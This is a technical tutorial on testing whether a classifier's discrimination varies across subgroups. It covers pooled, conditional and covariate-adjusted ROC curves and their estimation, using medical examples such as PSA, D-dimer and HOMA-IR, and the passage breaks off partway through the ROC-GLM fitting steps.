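# Testing whether a classifier's discrimination varies across subgroups with conditional and covariate-adjusted ROC curves

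## Scores, ROC curves and the ways a covariate can matter

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph that shows how well a numerical score separates two classes of people, such as patients with and without a disease, or borrowers who will and will not default. It dates from the Second World War, when it was used to measure how well radar operators distinguished enemy aircraft from flocks of birds. Psychologists and radiologists later adopted it, and it is now a standard tool for evaluating machine-learning classifiers, as Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020) recount in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*.

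An ordinary ROC curve treats everyone as one population, which can hide differences in performance between subgroups. Inácio and colleagues analysed data on 2,212 Spanish adults without diabetes to see how well HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance, identifies people with metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, was 0.691 in women and 0.695 in men. But when they let the curve depend on age, performance barely changed with age in men and appeared to decline with age in women.

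Age is a covariate here, meaning a characteristic by which performance may vary. We need some concepts and methods before we can judge whether a pattern like the one in women is real, and what it would mean if it were.

### From a score to a curve

A score is the number that a model or test gives each person, with higher values suggesting class 1. A case is a person who truly belongs to class 1, and a control is a person who truly belongs to class 0. To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold and labels everyone who scores at or above it positive.

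The true positive rate is the share of cases that score at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of controls that do. Medical papers call the true positive rate sensitivity and usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. The ROC curve plots the pair for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A score unrelated to case status gives the diagonal, while a perfect score gives a curve through the top left corner, where every case and no control is at or above the threshold.

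For a continuous score the whole curve fits in one formula:

ROC(p) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p))

Here p is a false positive rate between 0 and 1, F₀(y) is the share of controls who score y or less, and F₁(y) is the same share among cases. The inverse function F₀⁻¹ takes a share and returns the score that this share of controls are at or below. At p = 0.1, for example, F₀⁻¹(0.9) is the score that only 10% of controls exceed. F₁ of that score is the share of cases at or below it, and one minus this is the share of cases above it, which is the true positive rate.

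The ROC curve depends only on how the score ranks people, so rescaling the score without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged. For the same reason, the curve does not show whether the score is calibrated, that is, whether the outcome occurs in 20% of the people to whom a model gives a 20% risk. The curve also does not depend on how common cases are, because the true positive rate is calculated only among cases and the false positive rate only among non-cases.

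### Counting the AUC

The usual one-number summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a random case scores above a random control, with ties counted as half. Take three cases who score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three controls who score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. They form nine pairs, each counted as 1 if the case scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

| | Control at 0.7 | Control at 0.4 | Control at 0.2 | Total |
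|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case at 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Case at 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Case at 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The AUC is 6½ divided by 9, or about 0.72. The area under the ROC curve for these six people, drawn with straight lines between its points, is the same. The count of 6½ is the Mann–Whitney statistic. In a small sample, a single score can change the AUC substantially. If the middle case had scored 0.75 instead of 0.6, the AUC would have been 0.83.

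The AUC has a limitation because nobody in practice has to tell which member of a pair is the case and which is the control. For this reason, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, prefer to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate that users can accept. It also matters a great deal that the ordinary AUC pairs cases and controls regardless of age, so a 75-year-old case may be compared with a 45-year-old control.

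### The binormal model

It helps to have a model in which the effect of a covariate can be worked out on paper. In the simplest version of the binormal model, scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each class, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ among controls, and m₁ and s₁ among cases. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The curve is then

ROC(p) = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(p)), with a = (m₁ − m₀)/s₁ and b = s₀/s₁.

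The AUC comes from a short argument. Subtract a random control's score from a random case's. The difference is itself normal, with mean m₁ − m₀ and variance s₀² + s₁², and the AUC is the chance that it comes out positive:

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²))

With means one unit apart and both standard deviations equal to 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or 0.76. The ROC curve depends only on the ranks of the scores, so the model holds as long as some order-preserving transformation would make the scores normal in both classes. Inácio and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the model approximates a wide range of real curves well.

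The formula also shows why two ROC curves can differ even when their AUCs are equal. If the means stay one unit apart but the controls' scores are less spread out (s₀ = 0.5) and the cases' scores are more spread out (s₁ = 1.32), the AUC is still 0.76. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate is 55%, compared with 26% when the spreads were equal. Comparing two subgroups by AUC alone would miss this difference.

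### Telling a difference from chance

Two subgroups in a sample will almost never have identical ROC curves, even if the score works equally well in both populations. Four standard ideas deal with this problem.

A null hypothesis is the precise statement that we try to refute with a test. Here it might be that the ROC curve is the same at every age.

A p-value is the probability of getting data that depart from the null hypothesis at least as much as the observed data do, if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large one does not prove that two curves are equal.

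A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, such as a difference between two AUCs. The method used to compute a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A wider interval means the estimate is less precise.

To estimate a result's sampling error with the bootstrap, the analyst draws people at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst then recalculates the result and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the recalculated results is the estimate of sampling error.

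The bootstrap can also give a p-value, provided the calculation mimics what would happen if the null hypothesis were true. In *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves*, Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga (2024) calculate the p-value as the share of bootstrap statistics at least as large as the observed one. If 30 out of 1,000 are that large, p is 0.03.

Janes and colleagues compare two hearing tests for newborns. After adjustment for age and sex, the first test had an AUC of 0.629 and the second 0.601. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, resampling children rather than ears because a child's two ears are not independent. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.069 to 0.012, with p = 0.17. The data show no clear difference, but they are compatible with the second test's AUC being almost 0.07 lower.

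In very large samples, by contrast, even small differences in AUC can be statistically significant, so p-values should be reported with the size of the difference. Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, used more than eight million assessments to test a machine-learning model that predicts whether nursing-home residents will need help with nine daily activities, such as bathing and walking. In one set of three-month predictions, the average AUC ranged only from 0.586 to 0.595 across four racial groups, but the differences were statistically significant for all nine activities.

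### Three things age can do

"Performance depends on age" can mean several things. Janes and colleagues distinguish covariates that shift the scores of cases and controls alike, those that change how far apart the two classes' scores lie, and those that predict the class itself. Age does each of these in some settings.

A covariate can shift everyone's scores with little effect on discrimination. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in blood to screen for prostate cancer, tends to rise as men age, whether or not they have cancer. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary effects of risk-adapted PSA screening for prostate cancer*, used PSA to predict cancer over ten years among men in a large American screening trial. The AUC was 0.832 in men under 60 and 0.808, 0.806 and 0.809 in successively older groups, so discrimination barely changed after 60. The best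 threshold, however, rose from 1.41 to 2.12 nanograms per millilitre. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, studied American physicians and also found that PSA's discrimination varied very little with age.

In a binormal model where scores have mean 0 in controls and 1 in cases, both with standard deviation 1, a threshold of 1 gives a false positive rate of 16% and a true positive rate of 50%. Adding 0.5 to everyone's score without changing the threshold raises these rates to 31% and 69%. The shift moves the group along the same ROC curve, so the AUC stays at 0.76.

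That movement can be severe. D-dimer is a protein fragment that doctors measure to rule out blood clots, and its level also rises with age. In *Raising the D-dimer bar*, Fatah, Catella and colleagues (2025) report pooled results from 13 cohorts in which one fixed threshold had a specificity of 66.8% in patients under 50 and 14.7% in those over 80. The false positive rate therefore rose from about 33% to about 85%. A threshold that rises with age increased specificity in the oldest group to 35.2% and kept sensitivity above 97%. Specificity was still well below that of the youngest group, so age may do more than shift D-dimer levels. D-dimer may also separate the classes less well in very old patients, but rates at one or two thresholds are not enough to establish this.

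**Changing the separation.** In the HOMA-IR data, for example, the median score (on a logarithmic scale) among people aged 35 or under was 1.06 for cases and 0.53 for controls. Among those over 60, it was 0.82 for cases and 0.60 for controls, a gap less than half as large. No choice of threshold can undo this, because the scores of cases and controls overlap more in the older group.

The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in the nursing-home model. For the version that also uses an earlier assessment of the resident, Ngana and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.808 for twelve-month predictions in residents under 60. The AUC fell with each older age group, to 0.717 at 80 and over. In the binormal model with equal spreads, this drop corresponds to the two means going from about 1.23 standard deviations apart to about 0.81.

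**Predicting the class.** Colorectal cancer mostly affects older people, so age alone helps identify cases. Virdee, Birks and colleagues (2026), in *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*, used records from 6.5 million patients in England to test models that combine age with trends in routine blood counts. The AUC (called the c-statistic in the paper) was 0.73 in men and 0.74 in women. Within age bands, it was only 0.54 to 0.63 in men and 0.58 to 0.63 in women.

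Age may account for the rest. Male cases had a mean age of 71.6 with a standard deviation of 10.3, and male controls had a mean of 61.6 with a standard deviation of 13.7. With age itself as the score, the binormal formula gives an AUC of about 0.72. This estimate is rough because ages in a study that starts at 40 are not normally distributed, but it is close to the full model's AUC. Most of the model's apparent discrimination in the whole population could therefore be the ability to tell older men from younger ones, which is useful for ranking all adults over 40 but doesn't help a doctor choose among patients who are all 70.

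This can happen even when the covariate is not the score's main component. Janes and Pepe construct an example in which a score and a covariate each separate the classes well and have a correlation of 0.9. The score's AUC is 0.86 overall but 0.60 among people who share the same covariate value.

These effects often occur together. In the colorectal study, age predicted the cancer, and the AUC also tended to decline from younger to older age bands.

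A subgroup test of discrimination checks whether the separation between cases and controls changes with a covariate, for example whether cases and controls of the same age are as easy to tell apart at 45 as at 75. If age shifts the scores of both classes equally, their separation stays the same, even if error rates at a common threshold differ greatly between ages. A finding of no difference therefore would not show that a fixed threshold, like the one for D-dimer, works equally well at all ages. A high overall AUC does not bear on the question either, because differences in age between cases and controls may account for much of it.

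Statisticians developed these methods for medical tests, and fairly late. In *Adjusting for Covariates in Studies of Diagnostic, Screening, or Prognostic Markers*, Janes and Pepe (2007) wrote that covariate adjustment had long been routine in studies of treatments and causes of disease but had received little attention in research on markers, the medical term for scores. The mathematics also applies outside medicine. Inácio and colleagues define a diagnostic test broadly enough to include any continuous classifier, so the output of a machine-learning model qualifies without modification.

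## Choosing between the pooled, conditional and covariate-adjusted curves

An analyst can use the same scores, true classes and ages to draw an ROC curve that ignores age, a separate curve for each age, or an average of the separate curves. These can differ greatly even when calculated correctly, because they describe different ways of using the score.

### Definitions

The pooled ROC curve is the ordinary one, which ignores the covariate:

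ROC(p) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p))

Each point on the pooled ROC curve corresponds to a single threshold for everyone. An analyst needs this curve to measure how well the score separates cases from controls across a whole population when age is ignored, as in a screening programme that sends every adult above one cut-off for further tests. The result applies only to populations with a similar mix of ages among cases and among controls.

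The conditional ROC curve, which many papers call covariate-specific, compares cases and controls who share one covariate value x:

ROCₓ(p) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p | x) | x)

Here F₀(y | x) and F₁(y | x) are the shares F₀(y) and F₁(y) calculated only among people with covariate value x. The area under the conditional curve is the conditional AUC. Discrimination varies with age when the conditional curves differ across ages.

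The conditional ROC curve at x needs both cases and controls with that covariate value, so Pardo-Fernández, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Van Keilegom (2014), in *A Review on ROC Curves in the Presence of Covariates*, limit it to values that occur in both classes. They add that some covariates of interest apply to only one class. For example, patients have a disease stage but healthy people do not, so a curve for stage III can only compare stage III patients with controls in general.

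The covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) is a single curve that describes how well the score separates cases from controls of the same age, on average over the cases. To find its height at a false positive rate of 10%, an analyst finds, for each age, the threshold that 10% of controls of that age exceed. The height is the share of all cases who exceed the threshold for their own age.

Pardo-Fernández and colleagues recommend conditional curves when discrimination varies with the covariate, and the covariate-adjusted curve (AROC) when the covariate shifts the scores but does not affect discrimination. In the second case, the conditional curves are all the same, and the AROC equals that common curve.

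### Two ways to write the AROC

Let Y₁ and X₁ be the score and the covariate value of a random case. The description in terms of thresholds becomes

AROC(p) = P(Y₁ > F₀⁻¹(1 − p | X₁)).

Now consider only the cases with covariate value x. They all face the same threshold, F₀⁻¹(1 − p | x), and the share of them who exceed it is 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p | x) | x). By definition this is ROCₓ(p). The share among all cases is the average of these shares, weighted by how many cases have each covariate value:

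AROC(p) = ∫ ROCₓ(p) dH₁(x)

H₁ is the distribution of the covariate among cases. When the covariate defines a few groups instead of being continuous, the integral becomes a sum of the groups' curves, each weighted by that group's share of the cases. Janes and Pepe, who introduced the AROC, give both forms.

The weights come from the cases because a true positive rate is a share of cases. The false positive rate needs no weights because if 10% of controls at every age exceed the threshold, then 10% of all controls do, whatever their age distribution.

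The covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) averages the conditional ROC curves over the cases' covariate distribution. The area under it, or adjusted area, averages the conditional AUCs with the same weights. Janes and colleagues interpret this area as the probability that a random case scores above a random control with the same covariate value.

An analyst can also get the AROC by replacing everyone's score with its percentile among controls with the same covariate value, such as age, and drawing an ordinary pooled ROC curve of the percentiles. Janes and Pepe compare this to the way doctors standardise a child's weight for height and sex. A case's percentile, called its placement value, is the share of those controls who score below that case. A case exceeds the threshold for their age at false positive rate p when their placement value is above 1 − p, so the cases' placement values determine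 the whole AROC, and their mean is the adjusted area.

### One score, two age groups, three pooled AUCs

Suppose a score rises with age by the same amount in cases and controls, and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every group. The mean is 0 for young controls, 1.5 for young cases, 2 for old controls and 3.5 for old cases. Cases average 1.5 higher than controls in both age groups, so the binormal formula gives a conditional AUC of Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.856, in each. The two conditional curves and the AROC are identical.

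The pooled AUC also includes pairs in which the case and control differ in age. The mean score of old cases is 3.5 above that of young controls, so an old case scores higher than a young control with probability Φ(3.5/√2) = 0.993. The mean score of young cases is 0.5 below that of old controls, so a young case scores higher than an old control with probability Φ(−0.5/√2) = 0.362. The pooled AUC is the average of the probabilities for the four kinds of pair, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If 80% of cases and 20% of controls are old, 80% × 80% = 64% of pairs consist of an old case and a young control.

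| Pair | Chance that the case scores higher | Share of pairs: half of cases and half of controls old | Share of pairs: 80% of cases and 20% of controls old | Share of pairs: 20% of cases and 80% of controls old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young case, young control | 0.856 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Old case, old control | 0.856 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Old case, young control | 0.993 | 25% | 64% | 4% |
| Young case, old control | 0.362 | 25% | 4% | 64% |
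| **Pooled AUC** | | **0.77** | **0.92** | **0.55** |

For the middle mix the sum is 0.32 × 0.856 + 0.64 × 0.993 + 0.04 × 0.362 = 0.924.

The score discriminates equally well in both age groups in all three populations, but its pooled AUC ranges from barely better than guessing to excellent. A pooled AUC above or below the group AUCs is therefore not evidence of unequal discrimination. All three pooled AUCs are still correct. In the middle population, a random case outscores a random control 92% of the time, but much of that success comes from the cases being older.

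The true positive rates differ even more. At a false positive rate of 10%, the AROC gives 59% in all three populations, while the pooled curve gives 42%, 78% and 17%, in the order of the table.

Differences between study centres can produce the same effect as differences between age groups. Janes and colleagues simulate a marker that has higher values in one centre than in another but separates cases from controls equally well in both. The pooled curve overstates this separation when cases make up 36% of the people in the low-scoring centre and 83% in the high-scoring one, and understates it when cases make up half of the people in each centre.

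Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the pair-by-pair rule for any number of groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical machine learning, had already given the two-group version. Sudjianto and Liu suggest that a low AUC for pairs from different groups may point to miscalibration or bias, but a perfectly calibrated risk score can also produce one. If a disease is much more common among old people, such a score can rank many healthy old people above young patients.

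They also illustrate the opposite danger, where a good pooled AUC hides poor discrimination within a group. In their six-person example, the pooled AUC is 0.89, but the AUC in one of the two groups is 0.5. Because that 0.5 is based on only two pairs, the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't indicate how often such cases occur.

### Why averaging the conditional curves does not give the pooled curve

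It is tempting to assume that a curve for everyone must be some average of the curves for each group. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, show where this goes wrong. Take one common threshold, and let pₓ be the false positive rate that it produces among controls with covariate value x. The overall false positive rate is the average of these rates over the controls' covariate distribution, H₀. The overall true positive rate is an average over the cases' distribution:

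p = ∫ pₓ dH₀(x), ROC(p) = ∫ ROCₓ(pₓ) dH₁(x)

The AROC combines points from the conditional curves at the same false-positive rate p, while the pooled curve combines points at a different rate pₓ for each. In the two-age-group example, a common threshold flags a far larger share of old controls than young ones, so the pooled curve combines a point far along the old group's curve with a point near the start of the young group's. The pooled curve also depends on the age distribution of the controls, but the AROC does not.

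The pooled and covariate-adjusted AUCs can differ considerably in real data. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez measured how well body mass index identifies adults with clusters of cardiovascular risk factors. The pooled AUC was 0.766 (95% interval 0.747 to 0.783), and the AUC adjusted for age and sex was 0.667 (0.639 to 0.695). They attribute the difference to the ability of age and sex to distinguish the two classes. One cannot tell from the drop whether body mass index works better at some ages than at others, because such a drop can occur whether or not the conditional curves are equal.

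In the extreme case, all the apparent discrimination comes from group membership. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which points are spread evenly within each of two regions of a square, but more densely in one region than in the other. The horizontal coordinate, used as a score for where points occur, has an AUC of 0.73 over the whole square, but AUCs of 0.47 and 0.50 within the two regions, which are no better than chance. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within the groups.

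The pooled curve and the AROC coincide when the controls' scores have the same distribution at every covariate value. Every group then has the same threshold for a given false positive rate, so setting thresholds jointly or separately makes no difference. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes an R package for ROC analysis, stresses that equal conditional curves are not enough to make the two curves coincide. The two can also coincide when the conditional curves differ. In one of the simulated scenarios of Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues, the controls' scores do not depend on the covariate but the cases' scores rise with it. The conditional curves range from almost the diagonal to almost perfect discrimination, yet the pooled curve equals the AROC. An analyst who tests only whether the pooled curve and the AROC agree could therefore miss a severe difference between subgroups.

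### How the adjusted curve can hide a weak group

The AROC removes the comparisons between people of different ages, but it remains an average. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in another, and 80% of the cases are in the second group. The adjusted area is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74.

If 80% of the cases belong to a subgroup with an area under the curve of 0.9 and 20% to a subgroup with an area of 0.7, the covariate-adjusted area is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. A reader who sees only the 0.86 cannot tell that the model does much worse for a fifth of the cases. Poor discrimination is even harder to notice in a smaller subgroup. If the second subgroup contributes 5% of the cases and the score does no better than chance there (an area of 0.5), the adjusted area is still 0.88.

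The covariate-adjusted AUC can differ between hospitals even when the model performs identically within each group, because the hospitals have different mixes of cases. If one hospital reports 0.74 and another 0.86 for this reason, readers may wrongly conclude that the model works better at the second. Reporting the conditional AUCs and each group's share of the cases alongside the adjusted AUC avoids this mistake.

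That advice is hard to follow in small studies. Janes and Pepe recommend the AROC as a summary partly because a small study may have too few people at each covariate value to estimate the conditional curves precisely. The AROC can then give a usable estimate of average performance, but a group with few cases has little influence on it, so it cannot replace the missing evidence about that group.

One can also weight by controls instead of cases. In *Covariate adjustment in continuous biomarker assessment*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2021) set thresholds so that the true positive rate is the same at every covariate value, then average the specificity over the controls. They do this because, when doctors look for aggressive prostate cancer, a missed cancer usually does much more harm than a false alarm, which a biopsy would correct. They therefore fix the true positive rate at, say, 95% for everyone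 and measure how many healthy men would avoid a biopsy.

Their curve is also called a "covariate-adjusted ROC curve", but its area is an average of conditional AUCs over the controls. Whether we weight by cases or by controls makes no difference if the conditional curves are all the same, but it can make a large difference if they vary. For example, if two groups have AUCs of 0.9 and 0.7, and the weaker group contains 80% of the cases but only 20% of the controls, weighting by cases gives 0.74 and weighting by controls gives 0.86.

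### Other meanings of "covariate-adjusted"

Some papers use "covariate-adjusted" for the conditional curve. *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Yao, Craiu and Reiser, 2009) uses "covariate-adjusted AUC" for the probability that a case outscores a control when both have the covariate value z. This is the conditional AUC, which depends on z. Readers can usually tell from the formula which quantity a paper means. If the result still depends on a covariate value, it is conditional, and if the formula averages over the cases' covariate values, it is the AROC.

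Adjusting for age is also different from adding age to the model. Janes and Pepe give an example in which the covariate separates the classes well, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart, while the score separates them poorly, with means 0.5 apart. The correlation between the two is 0.1. Under their normal model, the best combination of score and covariate has an AUC of 0.86, but the score's adjusted AUC, which measures how well it separates the classes among people with the same covariate value, is only 0.60. Even if a machine-learning model already uses age as an input, its ROC curve still needs adjustment for age to measure how well its output separates the classes among people of the same age.

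### What matching on age does

Researchers often match controls to cases, for example by recruiting one healthy 70-year-old for each 70-year-old patient. The controls then have the same age distribution as the cases, so age cannot predict who is a case within the study. The pooled curve from such data is still not adjusted for age.

Return to the population where 80% of cases and 20% of controls are old, and where the pooled AUC is 0.92. If researchers match the controls to the cases, 80% of the controls in the study are old. Pairs of the same age now make up 68% of all pairs, and the two kinds of mixed pairs make up 16% each. The pooled AUC becomes

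0.68 × 0.856 + 0.16 × 0.993 + 0.16 × 0.362 = 0.80.

Matching has lowered the pooled AUC from well above 0.856, the AUC within each age group, to below it. The pooled AUC still includes mixed pairs, and the gain from comparing old cases with young controls is smaller than the loss from comparing young cases with old controls. The study's AUC of 0.80 does not describe the original population or either age group.

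Matching leaves the AROC at 0.856. It changes how many controls of each age enter the study, but not the distribution of scores among controls of the same age, which is all the AROC uses from the controls. The weights also stay the same, because the cases are still a random sample of cases.

This downward shift is a general result when the conditional curves are all the same and concave, meaning that each further increase in the false positive rate brings a smaller increase in the true positive rate. In a matched study, a common threshold produces different false positive rates at different ages, with an average of p. Because the conditional curve is concave, the average true positive rate across ages cannot exceed the curve's true positive rate at p. The pooled curve therefore lies at or below the common conditional curve.

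Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez state that the result also holds when the conditional curves differ. Their proof does not support this, because at one step it evaluates each group's curve at the false positive rates of other groups. A small example shows that the broader claim is false. Suppose two groups each contain half of the cases and half of the controls, with all standard deviations equal to 1. In one group, cases and controls both have mean score 0, so the score cannot separate them. In the other, controls have mean −2 and cases have mean 2. The adjusted AUC is 0.75, but the pooled AUC is 0.84. So when discrimination varies, matching does not guarantee that the pooled curve lies at or below the adjusted one.

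Janes and Pepe found in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* that matching is, in many settings, the most efficient way to choose controls by their covariate values, provided the analysis adjusts for the matching covariates. They also found that matching makes it much harder to estimate how much a marker adds to those covariates.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, used simulated data and a study of how to identify critically ill patients to measure the bias that arises when researchers don't adjust for matching. Standard analyses of matched data underestimated the performance of the marker on its own and overestimated its added value by a factor of two to ten. In some examples they ranked two markers in the wrong order. The bias was worst when the marker was highly correlated with the matching factors.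 Matched data alone cannot correct it, because the researchers deliberately chose a mix of controls that differs from the population's. Fan and colleagues correct it by adding information on how the matching factors are distributed in the population.

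## Estimating the curves from data

The conditional ROC curve at age 62 compares cases aged 62 with controls aged 62, but most datasets contain only a handful of each, so an analyst also has to use data from people of other ages. The four main ways to do this are splitting people into age bands, modelling the scores, modelling the ROC curve itself, and fitting flexible Bayesian models. Each can give a wrong estimate even when the plotted curve looks smooth and plausible.

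### Splitting people into bands

Stratification means dividing people into groups and drawing an ordinary ROC curve for each. It needs no model of how scores depend on the covariate, and it suits a covariate with few values, such as sex.

Estimating a separate curve in each group works less well for age. In a wide age band, a 59-year-old case may still be compared with a 41-year-old control, so some of the distortion of the pooled curve remains. Narrow bands may contain too few people for precise estimates. Pardo-Fernández and colleagues studied how well body mass index identifies people with cardiovascular risk factors, in data that included 136 female cases and 625 female controls. If five age bands divided these women evenly, each would hold about 27 cases and 125 controls. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.75 would extend about 0.11 in each direction. Real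 bands would be less even, since the cases tend to be older.

Software may not warn about strata with too few controls. The Stata commands that Janes and colleagues wrote require only two controls in each stratum that contains a case. With two controls and no ties, a case's placement value can only be 0, ½ or 1.

A kernel estimate replaces the fixed bands with a window that slides along the age scale. To estimate the share of controls aged x who score y or less, the analyst counts all controls but gives more weight to those close to x in age:

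F̂₀(y | x) = Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h) I(yᵢ ≤ y) / Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the age and score of control i, and I(yᵢ ≤ y) is 1 if the score is at or below y and 0 otherwise. The weight function k is highest at zero, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the window. The analyst computes the same estimate for cases and substitutes both into the definition of the conditional curve.

### Modelling the scores of cases and controls

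Induced regression describes how scores change with age in each class and works out the ROC curve that follows. The usual starting point is a location-scale model:

controls: Y₀ = μ₀(x) + σ₀(x)ε₀

cases: Y₁ = μ₁(x) + σ₁(x)ε₁

The functions μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the mean scores at age x, and σ₀(x) and σ₁(x) are the standard deviations. The errors ε₀ and ε₁ have mean 0 and variance 1. The model's main assumption is that the distributions of these errors do not depend on age. Age can therefore shift the distribution of scores and stretch or compress it, but it cannot make a symmetric distribution skewed or add a second peak.

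Write G₀ and G₁ for the cumulative distribution functions of the errors. The conditional curve then takes three steps.

1. Find the threshold c that a share p of controls aged x exceed: c = μ₀(x) + σ₀(x)G₀⁻¹(1 − p).
2. Express that threshold in standard deviations from the mean of cases aged x. This gives (c − μ₁(x))/σ₁(x) = b(x)G₀⁻¹(1 − p) − a(x), where a(x) = (μ₁(x) − μ₀(x))/σ₁(x) and b(x) = σ₀(x)/σ₁(x).
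3. Take the share of cases aged x who lie above it: ROCₓ(p) = 1 − G₁(b(x)G₀⁻¹(1 − p) − a(x)).

So a(x) is the gap between the two means, measured in the cases' standard deviations, and b(x) is the ratio of the spreads. If neither changes with age, the ROC curve does not change either. With normal errors the result is the binormal curve again, with coefficients that depend on age:

ROCₓ(p) = Φ(a(x) + b(x)Φ⁻¹(p)), AUC(x) = Φ(a(x)/√(1 + b(x)²))

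Suppose the fitted mean for controls is 0.2 + 0.04 × age, with standard deviation 1, and the mean for cases is 4.4 at every age, with standard deviation 1.5. At 45 the controls' mean is 2.0, so a = 2.4/1.5 = 1.6 and the AUC is 0.91. At 75 the controls' mean is 3.2, so a = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and the AUC is 0.75. At a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate falls from 77% at 45 to 48% at 75. Similarly, in a linear fit to the synthetic data that *ROCnReg* analyses, women's body mass index rises with age in controls but hardly changes in cases.

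To fit the model, the analyst regresses scores on age separately in cases and controls, estimates the spread from the squared residuals, and standardises the residuals. The analyst can then assume normal errors or use the observed distribution of the standardised residuals. Versions of the method differ mainly in how much of the model the analyst specifies in advance. The simplest version has straight-line means, constant spreads and normal errors. The most flexible version that Pardo-Fernández and colleagues describe estimates the means and spreads with kernel smoothers and the error distributions from the residuals, but it handles only one continuous covariate.

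Induced regression makes good use of small samples because it uses cases of every age to estimate the cases' error distribution. For the same reason, a mistake in one part of the age range can affect the curve at other ages. A single atypical score can also drastically change the coefficients of a least-squares fit, as Inácio, Lourenço and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust and flexible inference for the covariate-specific receiver operating characteristic curve*. Their method gives full weight to residuals within 1.345 standard deviations of zero and progressively less weight to larger ones. When the errors are normal, it is still about 95% as efficient as least squares in large samples.

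### Scores near 0 and 1

Machine-learning models often output probabilities, which can pile up near 0 or 1. A common remedy is the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out both ends of the scale. It preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves the true ROC curve unchanged.

The estimate can change a lot, however, because a location-scale model uses means and standard deviations, which depend on more than the order of the scores. Suppose the logits of a model's scores are normal with standard deviation 1 in every group. Among young people, the mean logit is −8 for controls and −6.5 for cases, which correspond to risks of 0.03% and 0.15%. Among old people, the means are −0.75 and 0.75, or 32% and 68%. The means differ by 1.5 in both age groups, so the true AUC is 0.86 in both.

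A location-scale model with normal errors recovers the constant AUC across ages if the analyst fits it to the logits. If the analyst fits it to the raw probabilities, it gives an AUC of 0.72 for the young and 0.86 for the old, which would lead the analyst to report wrongly that discrimination improves with age. This happens because young people's raw scores are so skewed that a few large values inflate the standard deviations, and a larger sample does not help. Using the observed residuals instead of normal errors would not fully solve the problem, because it would pool skewed errors from the young with nearly symmetric ones from the old.

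The logit is infinite for scores of exactly 0 or 1, and it turns a score of 10⁻¹² into −27.6, which may be an outlier. It also cannot separate people whose scores are tied, for instance because the software rounded them all to 0.00.

Sewak and Hothorn (2022), in *Transformation models for ROC analysis*, estimate the transformation from the data instead of choosing one. They assume that the scores, once transformed by some increasing function h, follow a location-scale model with a known error distribution, such as the normal. h then cancels out of the formula for the ROC curve. The method also accommodates ordinal scores and measurements below an instrument's detection limit. However, the same h must apply to both classes at every age. In most of their work, they also hold the spread constant, which keeps the ROC curve concave but rules out differences in spread on the transformed scale.

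### Regressing the ROC curve itself

Direct regression skips the model for the cases' scores and describes how the curve depends on age. The standard form is the ROC-GLM, named after the generalised linear model, a family of regressions that includes logistic regression. With one covariate, a common version is

ROCₓ(p) = Φ(α₀ + α₁Φ⁻¹(p) + α₂x + α₃xΦ⁻¹(p)).

The coefficient α₂ raises or lowers the curve as x increases, and α₃ lets the effect of x differ between low and high false positive rates. If α₃ is zero, the model has the same form as induced regression with normal errors, straight-line means and constant spreads, where α₁ corresponds to b and α₀ + α₂x corresponds to a(x).

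The fitting method uses the fact that ROCₓ(p) is a probability, namely the chance that a case aged x exceeds the threshold for that age at false positive rate p. An analyst can therefore estimate it by regression on yes-or-no outcomes:

1. Choose a set of false positive rates, such as ten values between 0 and 1.
2. Model the controls' scores as a function of age.
3. Use that model to calculate each case's placement value.
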